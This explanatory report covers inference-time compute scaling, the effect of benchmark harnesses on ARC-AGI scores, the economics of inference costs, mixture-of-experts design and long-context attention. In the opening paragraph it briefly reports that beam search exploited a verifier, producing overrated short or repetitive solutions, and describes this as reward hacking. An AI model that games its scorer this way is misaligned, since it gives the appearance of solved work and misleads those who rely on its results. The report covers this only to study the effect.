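A month before o1-preview's release, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods on competition-level maths problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. Beam search beat best-of-N when the compute budget was small but often fell behind when it was large. On easy problems its results got worse as the budget grew, because the search found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, including some only a step or two long and others that ended in empty repetition. This was reward hacking again, though it happened without any training. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

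The researchers also trained the model to revise its own answers. A series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of separate attempts, but the software had to keep the best version, because otherwise the model turned about 38 percent of its correct answers back into wrong ones. Easy problems gained most from revision alone, and hard ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. When the researchers chose the method according to difficulty, they could roughly match or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples of each problem.

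They then asked whether a developer should train a larger model or give a smaller one more time to answer. That depends on how much people will use it. Suppose pretraining uses *D* tokens and the model will process *I* tokens over its working life. A model *M* times larger costs *M* times as much at both stages. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference, the smaller model reaches the same total if it multiplies its inference by

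*k* = *M* + 3(*M* − 1) × *D* ÷ *I*

For a model 14 times larger and *I* equal to *D*, *k* is 53, so the small model can use 53 times as much compute on each answer. If people use the model ten times as much, *k* falls to about 18. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference could outperform one about 14 times larger on problems the small model already sometimes solved, particularly when expected use was light. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was more effective.

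Methods of using inference-time compute also differ in speed. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than a vote among many short ones, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the short chains ran in parallel.

OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against thinking time made the idea famous. The points lie close to a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy need exponentially growing computation. The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He pointed out that brute force, in which a model retries a problem until a checker accepts an answer, produces similar lines between about 20 and 80 percent accuracy. Ord guessed that o1 did better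 than brute force, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axis, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell by how much.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles that people find easy and on which GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The cost per puzzle was about $26 for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger run used 172 times as much computation and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of computation.

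These dollar figures are estimates, which ARC Prize later revised using the price of a related model, o3-pro. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different version. ARC Prize has asked for cost alongside accuracy ever since. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, reports that the top entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task.

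### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, and the difference was due to the harness.

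| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (thousands of dollars) | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49.8 | 96.7% | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38.2 | 98.0% | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48.1 | 98.4% | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 40.7 | 99.9% | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37.3 | 98.4% | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26.1 | 98.6% | 17.3 |

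In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations instead of losing them. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter than with the Standard harness.

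TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost the least in both harnesses, presumably because more thought before each action meant fewer actions and less repeated work later. In the Standard harness, moving from medium to high effort added 16 points, but the next two settings added only 4.5 and 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling-off as typical.

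OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

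OpenAI gains from a harness that favours its own models, but ARC Prize ran the September comparison itself. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and the adapter as a test of a model with its maker's tools. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 percent under the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

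The software alone accounts for the other 37 points, and the higher-scoring run cost less. However, a harness's effect depends partly on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it runs them under conditions that were rare in their training.

### How much of the progress comes from inference?

Ord then argued that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. Using test results from Epoch AI, he plotted accuracy against the number of tokens in the answer and drew a line through the reasoning model's results at different lengths. The older model's result lay a little below this line. Ord attributed the vertical gap to reinforcement learning, because it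 is the difference in accuracy at equal answer length, and the rest of the gain to the extra tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The method shows whether the extra compute is used in training or at inference, but it is less convincing about what caused the gains. The longest chains were about thirty times the length of the older model's answers, and that model could not have made good use of so many tokens. As Ord himself says, reinforcement learning made the longer chains possible. Much of the gain needed both reinforcement learning and longer chains, so there is no clearly right way to divide the credit between them.

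Ho and Arden Berg had measured the same advance differently in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They found that an ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match an early reasoning model on these three kinds of test.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference. Both panels of OpenAI's o1 chart appear to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. AIME accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more inference, or 30 points for each factor of ten, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times more reinforcement learning, or roughly 16 points. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take nearly four factors of ten, so Ord concluded that 10,000 times more reinforcement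 learning improves accuracy about as much as 100 times more inference. A chart from the launch of o3, covering four factors of ten, was fairly consistent with this estimate.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it used far less than pretraining. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected laboratories to rely increasingly on inference compute, which is needed again each time the model is used. He also saw this as a lesser kind of progress, because it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

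Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepted much of this. It agreed that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful, and that those outputs cost money, but disputed that the cost lasts. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took around 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and around 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

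The reply also called the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because Ord had read slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers, and a better training algorithm can more than double the slope. That criticism seems right, so the 10,000-fold figure is best treated as a guess. Epoch AI also had doubts about its own trend, because small models may eventually stop improving, and those trained on a larger model's outputs tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

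Some of the increase in spending may not be a problem. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, observed that people also charge more for longer jobs. If a model's cost stays at the same fraction of a human's as jobs get longer, the model isn't becoming less economical. The worry is that the fraction will rise. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not raise it, but his graphs used invented data. Ord replied that in the available measurements the cost curves of successive OpenAI models often crossed, with the newer model cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt answered that those measurements came from cutting agents off early, so they were weak evidence of how well the agents could work to a small budget. Ord agreed that this was a good point.

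### Is a finished task getting cheaper?

Prices per token are a poor guide here, because a reasoning model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Among the models offering the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5 to 10 times a year between 2024 and late 2025. The rate ranged from 1.7 times a year for the weakest group of models on GPQA Diamond to 31 times for the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the data were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

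The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI's argument and Ord's can therefore both be right, since the price of last year's capability falls quickly but a customer who always wants the best available result may never pay less.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Zhu tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for the capability of the models on sale. The adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year, far less than the 80 percent of a fivefold fall, and did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of completed tasks.

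The studies partly measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues looked at the cheapest models for each level of performance, as a customer who shops around would, whereas Zhu averaged over the whole market. Zhu's result for completed tasks is also weak evidence that prices have stopped falling, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His task data covered only 14 of the 87 models studied by Emberson and Roodman, who estimated that the cost of completing a task had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The evidence still suggests that prices have fallen rapidly for buyers who switch to the cheapest adequate model, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, and buyers who stay with one model benefit little.

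### Easy to adjust, but limited by chips

Inference-time compute is the easiest layer to change. A developer can raise or lower the reasoning effort for each question without changing the weights, and can reverse the choice at the next one. In Collingridge's terms, this is about as corrigible as a technical decision can be, because a mistake results in only one slow or poor answer.

Choosing the right effort setting takes some knowledge of the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five programming tasks. The agents solved four of them nearly every time at almost any setting, so extra thinking would have been wasted. The exception was one of those four tasks, where agents given only the original bug report succeeded 47 percent of the time at low effort and 99 percent at high effort. With ten carefully structured descriptions of the same task, they succeeded 99.6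 percent of the time overall, so a clearer request could help as much as more computation.

Harnesses can also be changed quickly, though they can tie a customer to a supplier. Only OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved for Astra. A company that builds its products around such a feature would have to rebuild and retest part of its software before moving to another lab's model.

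The larger constraint is the supply of chips. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and makes every answer ten times longer, it can serve only about a tenth as many answers. Longer answers also take up more memory, because attention reads the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The laboratory can raise prices, limit use or reduce the computation per answer. A capability that depends on heavy inference may therefore exist for months before many people can use it, and laws that classify models by training compute will not account for it.

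Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its inference spending at $2.7 billion, or 60 percent of revenue, with another $4.1 billion spent on computation for research and development. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that higher-than-expected inference costs were holding down Anthropic's margins, and that companies' total spending on AI was rising even as the price of a token fell. A laboratory can change its effort settings in an afternoon, but to offer high effort to everyone it needs more accelerators or a model that uses less computation per token.

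## Mixture of experts: an old idea that became the default for large models

Laboratories can reduce the computation per token by leaving most of a network idle. In a dense model every token uses all the parameters, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts increases the model's capacity to store what it learns, but the computation per token depends mainly on how many experts each token uses.

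Mixture of experts dates from 1991, but Meta rejected it for its largest model in July 2024. Meta adopted it less than a year later, and by 2026 it was the standard design for large models with published weights.

### From 1991 to DeepSeek-V3

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the approach in *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (1991). At that time the mixture was the whole model. In Jordan and Jacobs's 1994 version, the router gave every expert some weight, so every expert had to run and the design saved no computation.

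Shazeer, Mirhoseini, Hinton and colleagues (2017) made the mixture sparse in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their router kept the few experts with the highest scores and gave the rest a weight of zero, so the computer could skip them. They placed the experts between layers of an LSTM, an older kind of language network. In one series of experiments, they kept computation per word roughly constant while raising the number of experts from 4 to 4,096. The largest of these models had 24 percent lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. Their biggest model overall had 137 billion parameters.

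In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) brought sparse experts to the transformer. They replaced every other feed-forward layer with a set of experts and trained a model with 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Their best dense model, with only 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks on the same number of chips and translated less well.

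In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) reduced the number of experts used per token to one and trained models with up to a trillion parameters. They observed that complexity, communication overhead and unstable training had kept the method from spreading, and that software libraries and chips were still better suited to dense matrix multiplication. This is an example of the hardware lottery, although mixture of experts partly avoids it because each expert is an ordinary dense network.

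The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in late 2023. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), it was the first mixture of experts to match the best open models. It used 13 billion parameters per token and outperformed Meta's Llama 2, a dense model with 70 billion. DeepSeek then made its models much larger while using a smaller share of their parameters for each token. The table's 2026 figures come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026).

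| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (flagship preview) | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

### How a token reaches its experts

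DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because DeepSeek described it in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, from which the router chooses, and one shared expert, which processes every token. Routing takes four steps:

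1. The router holds a list of 7,168 numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies this list by the token's list, entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. It then adds the shared expert's output and the token's original list.

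If *u* is the token's list and *s* is an expert's score, the result is

output = *u* + shared expert(*u*) + sum over selected experts of *g* × expert(*u*), where *g* = *s* ÷ total of the selected scores

With two selected experts instead of eight, and scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

Gradient descent trains the router together with the experts. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the same experts selected, so the selection provides no useful gradient. But the weights on the experts' outputs change smoothly with the scores, so training can raise the weight of an expert whose output reduced the error. Shazeer and colleagues had thought that a router could only learn this way by comparing at least two experts, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough.

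Each expert in V3 has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, the routed experts hold about 97 percent of the model's parameters. DeepSeek uses many small experts, while Mixtral has eight larger ones per layer. Using more experts gives the model far more ways to combine what it has learned, since choosing 2 experts from 8 allows 28 combinations and choosing 8 from 256 allows about 410 trillion. The shared expert handles patterns that most tokens need, which reduces duplication among the others. Some developers omit it, including Meta in a large model of October 2026.

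Despite their name, experts seldom specialise neatly in subjects such as law or chemistry. In Mixtral, the choice of expert seemed to follow syntax more than subject. DeepSeek found clearer specialisation by subject in a model that balanced the load across experts less strictly.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without some correction, the router tends to keep selecting the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explained that the selected experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router selects them even more. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, but within a single network. The rarely selected experts learn little, and the chips that hold the most used ones become a bottleneck.

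Early mixture-of-experts transformers limited how many tokens each expert could process. If a batch has 1,000 tokens and a layer has 10 experts, an even share is 100 tokens each, and a margin of 25 percent raises the limit to 125. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 75 of them skip that layer's expert computation. Developers call these dropped tokens. A larger margin drops fewer tokens but wastes more memory and computation on unused slots.

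To make overflows rare, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, known as an auxiliary loss:

penalty = *α* × *N* × sum over experts of (*f* × *P*)

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens an expert receives and *P* is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, *N* times the sum is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the result is 4. Gradient descent can lower the penalty by reducing the probability the router gives to overloaded experts. A large value of the constant *α* makes the router spread tokens evenly even when a different choice would give better predictions. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

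DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses another method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.600 for a token and an underloaded one scores 0.595. After three steps their adjusted scores are 0.597 and 0.598, and the token goes to the underloaded expert. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights in the final sum still come from the original scores, so balancing interferes less with what the model learns.

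*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) compares the penalty and the bias with one type of router. The busiest expert's load was about 94 percent above an even share with the penalty and about 3 percent above it with the bias. Perplexity was almost the same, at 9.604 with the penalty and 9.599 with the bias. DeepSeek later tested the bias on a model with 229 billion parameters. Scores rose on most benchmarks, including by six points on one programming test, but fell by about one point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

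The benefit may come from balancing the experts' use across a whole batch of texts, rather than from the bias itself. The usual penalty required balance within each text, so a text about chemistry had to use all the experts about equally. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches instead, a model with a billion parameters reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 for the per-text penalty. DeepSeek-V3 kept a very weak penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects the common claim that V3 has no balancing loss.

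Developers also have to balance the load across chips, which is slightly different from balancing it across experts. If a chip holds several experts, one can be busy and another idle even when the chip's total load is average. DeepSeek-V2 therefore had separate penalties for imbalance across experts, devices and communication. Users' questions may also activate different experts from those that the training texts activated most. To handle this, DeepSeek places extra copies of the busiest experts on other chips and revises the selection periodically, for example every ten minutes.

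### Stability, communication and memory

Training was unstable partly because of low-precision number formats. A small rounding error in the router can send a token to a different expert, so it can have a much larger effect than an error elsewhere. When Fedus and colleagues trained a model with 16-bit numbers throughout, training failed. With 32-bit numbers it worked but was slower, at 1,160 examples per second instead of 1,390. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router kept training stable at the higher speed. DeepSeek similarly trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers but kept the router at higher precision. It reported no unrecoverable jumps in the loss and never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

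Communication is a problem because the experts are on different chips. Every expert layer must send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and at first communication took about as long as computation. Its engineers then limited each token to experts in at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could compute on one part of a batch while data for another part was moving. This hid nearly all the delay, but it used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data. DeepSeek asked chip makers for separate hardware to do that job, and some newer server designs suit expert models better.

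Having many experts also makes training harder. If 1,024 tokens each choose 4 of 256 experts, each expert receives only 16 tokens on average, and chips process such small groups inefficiently. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues solved this by pooling tokens from many chips before sending them to the experts. This works well for a laboratory with a large cluster but does little for a developer with only a few chips.

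Engineers can reduce these delays, but the memory requirement remains. All 671 billion parameters of V3 have to be in memory, although each token uses only 37 billion. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, compared with 405 for Llama 3.1 405B in the same format. A busy server cannot leave the unused experts in slow storage, because different tokens need different ones. If 100 tokens each picked 8 of 256 experts at random, the chance that no token picked a particular expert would be (1 − 8/256)^100, or about 4 percent. About 96 percent of the experts would be in use at once.

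DeepSeek generates V3's answers with groups of at least 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer. This setup suits a company with enough users to keep the chips busy, but not a person with one computer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still describes mixtures of experts as harder to serve than dense models, because routing produces irregular memory access and uneven loads.

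### How much computation it saves

The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token also works for a mixture of experts, but only the active parameters count.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Llama needed about 11.5 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's published figure for Llama agrees with this calculation. A dense model with all of V3's 671 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much as V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, and concludes that DeepSeek's model still follows the known scaling laws.

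DeepSeek pretrained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, all of V3's training came to $5.576 million. Like the figure for R1, this one leaves out earlier research and test runs.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat Llama 3.1 405B's on most benchmarks, with 61.6 against 49.0 percent on a set of competition maths problems and 87.1 against 84.4 percent on MMLU. Llama was slightly better at plain text prediction, the task closest to pretraining. These results don't show that sparsity alone made training 11.5 times more efficient, because DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data and trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead.

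Fedus and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on much smaller models. Their Switch-Base model did the same number of operations per token as T5-Base, a dense model. But on identical hardware, T5-Base processed 1,600 examples per second and Switch-Base only 1,000, so operation counts alone overstate Switch-Base's advantage. Switch-Base still learned more from each example. It reached a chosen level of quality in 63 hours, while T5-Large, a bigger dense model, took 131 hours and T5-Base did not reach it during the experiment.

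Having fewer active parameters also reduces computation after training. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter, V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion. That difference mattered more as reasoning models began to write much longer answers.

### Meta and Mistral change course

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, explains why the company stayed with a standard dense transformer instead of using a mixture of experts. Meta's researchers wanted to keep development simple enough to scale up, and chose the dense design "to maximize training stability". For similar reasons, they avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms in post-training. Choosing a dense model was defensible for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since a failure late in training would have wasted an enormous amount of computation.

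Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with sparse mixture-of-experts layers. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes this as a change that kept the basic structure of the standard transformer. Meta had to pretrain new weights and use software that could distribute experts over many chips, but it did not need a new training rule or a new type of chip.

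The two publications are about eight and a half months apart, but the time between the decisions is unknown. Meta had to train Llama 3 before publishing in July 2024, so it chose the design well before then. Llama 4 came out little more than three months after DeepSeek-V3, so V3 probably did not prompt the switch to mixture of experts. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 came out earlier and could have influenced it.

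How long the industry took to adopt mixture of experts depends heavily on the starting point. About three and a half years passed between GShard's 600-billion-parameter model of June 2020 and Mixtral, the first mixture of experts to match the best open models, compared with a median lag of 158 days for reasoning models. One would expect a long lag when a method needs new software, careful number formats and fast connections between chips. Most of the delay came before the method worked reliably, and adoption was much faster once developers could copy a proven design. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Raschka notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3's architecture, which Mistral also adopted for Mistral 3 Large.

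Mistral continued to release some dense models after Mixtral. Its Mistral Small line was dense, with 24 billion parameters, until March 2026, when a new version switched to a mixture of experts with 119 billion parameters, 6.6 billion of them active. The new model is about five times larger but does less than a third of the computation per token. A customer who ran the old version on one graphics card may therefore find that the new one needs less computation but doesn't fit in the card's memory.

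### Counting the models of 2026

Raschka's gallery makes it possible to check how far the change has gone. In late November 2026 it listed 93 models released that year.

| Total parameters | Mixture of experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 billion | 14 | 22 |
| More than 33 and up to 100 billion | 5 | 0 |
| More than 100 billion | 52 | 0 |
| All | 71 | 22 |

The largest dense model on the list has 33 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's size. Of the 52 models with more than 100 billion parameters, 51 have a published share of active parameters. That share is between 3 and 6 percent in 38 of them, and the median is 4.8 percent. The other 13 range from 2.9 to 11.5 percent, so developers agree more on using mixture of experts than on how sparse a model should be.

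One person selected the models on the list, and most of them have published weights. The list also counts related models separately. For example, it includes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and two further-trained versions of the same size. Removing such duplicates would change the totals but would not add any large dense models.

The bigger gap is the closed laboratories, some of which disclose nothing about their architectures. DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the architecture and size of both rivals blank. OpenAI used mixture of experts in gpt-oss, whose weights it published, but that is only indirect evidence about its flagship models. Closed laboratories have the same economic reasons to use experts, so they probably do so widely, but the gallery cannot confirm it.

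Small models often stay dense because memory on a phone or laptop usually runs out before computing power does, so it makes sense to use every parameter that fits. Meta released a dense model with 29.6 billion parameters in August 2026 and a mixture of experts with 816 billion two months later.

Some developers offer both designs at similar sizes. On 2 April 2026 Google released a dense Gemma 4 model with 30.7 billion parameters and a sparse one with 25.2 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. The two use the same general attention design and differ mainly in their feed-forward layers. Later that month Alibaba's Qwen team released a sparse Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, followed a week later by a dense one with 27 billion. At this size, developers can choose either design for each product without redesigning the rest of the model, though each version needs its own training run.

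## Attention for long inputs: repeated redesign and one reversal

A mixture of experts reduces the computation in a transformer's feed-forward layers but does not change attention. Attention becomes the larger computational burden when inputs are long, such as a whole code repository or a long history of tool calls. Developers redesigned attention repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax dropped a design that required less computation, returned to standard attention, and adopted a different reduced-computation design less than eight months later.

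### Why full attention is expensive

For every token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label and the value like the content behind the label. The layer multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions:

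output = sum over tokens of weight × value, where weight = exp(query · key ÷ √*d*) ÷ total of these terms

Here *d* is the length of the query and key. Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, with different queries, and each one is called a head.

An input of *N* tokens needs *N*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2 comparisons per head. Increasing the input from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore raises the number of comparisons about a hundredfold, from 500,500 to about 50 million.

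Memory is the other cost. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones, which the software stores in the KV cache so that it does not have to calculate them again:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

MiniMax M2.5 has 62 attention layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, which are both lists of 128 numbers (the head size), and each number takes 2 bytes. That makes 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes, or 248 KiB, per token.

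M2.5's context window, the longest text it can process at once, is 196,608 tokens, and a conversation of that length needs a 46.5 GiB cache. At 1,048,576 tokens, the cache would take up 248 GiB, more than the model's 230 billion parameters do at 8 bits each. Every conversation needs its own cache, and with full attention the chip has to read all of it for each new token.

According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Kimi K3 needs only 27 KiB of cache per token, and the flagship version of DeepSeek-V4 needs about 10 KiB. A million tokens would take about 27 GiB and 10 GiB respectively. The DeepSeek figure excludes a part of the cache that does not grow with the input.

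### Storing less for each token

Grouped-query attention already reduces M2.5's cache to 248 KiB per token by having query heads share keys and values. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, counts 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so six query heads share each set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the cache would take 1,488 KiB per token.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, from which the attention heads compute their keys and values. Kimi K2.5 uses it in 61 layers, almost as many as M2.5 has, and stores 68.6 KiB per token. This is 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 in M2.5.

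DeepSeek-V4 also shortens its cache by storing one entry for several tokens. The cache averages about 160 bytes per token per layer, compared with 1,152 in Kimi K2.5.

Grouped-query and latent attention reduce memory, but the model still compares each token with every earlier one.

### Reading fewer tokens

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so computation grows in proportion to input length. Older information can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer can carry it one window further. Developers usually add some full-attention layers, typically one for every three or five sliding-window layers.

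Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 shows how much memory this saves. The gallery gives its cache as 217.5 KiB per token, nearly as much as M2.5's, but 195 KiB of that belongs to 39 layers that store only the last 128 tokens. Beyond that length, the cache grows only in the other 9 layers, by 22.5 KiB per token, which is less than in Kimi K3.

An attention window that is too small makes a model's answers less accurate and longer. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) tested several window sizes on the 2025 AIME mathematics exams. The model scored 34.2 percent with full attention, writing about 19,000 tokens per answer, and 27.7 percent with a window of 2,048 tokens, writing about 48,000. A window of 8,192 tokens matched full attention, at 35.8 percent, and was faster. At a length of 128,000 tokens, it produced 2,788 tokens per second, compared with 448 for full attention.

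A sliding window fixes in advance which tokens the model can use, whereas sparse attention with an indexer selects them for each new token. DeepSeek released this design in September 2025 in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp. The indexer, a small component, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then reads only the highest-scoring tokens.

To isolate the effect of sparse attention, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with the same settings as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and described the results as on par. Across six of the reasoning tests DeepSeek listed, V3.2-Exp did worse on four, the same on one and better on one. The largest drop was 2.5 points, on a mathematics contest. These differences are small, but none of the six tests involves questions about a long document.

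MiniMax's version selects blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens, which chips can read more efficiently than scattered ones. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe four steps:

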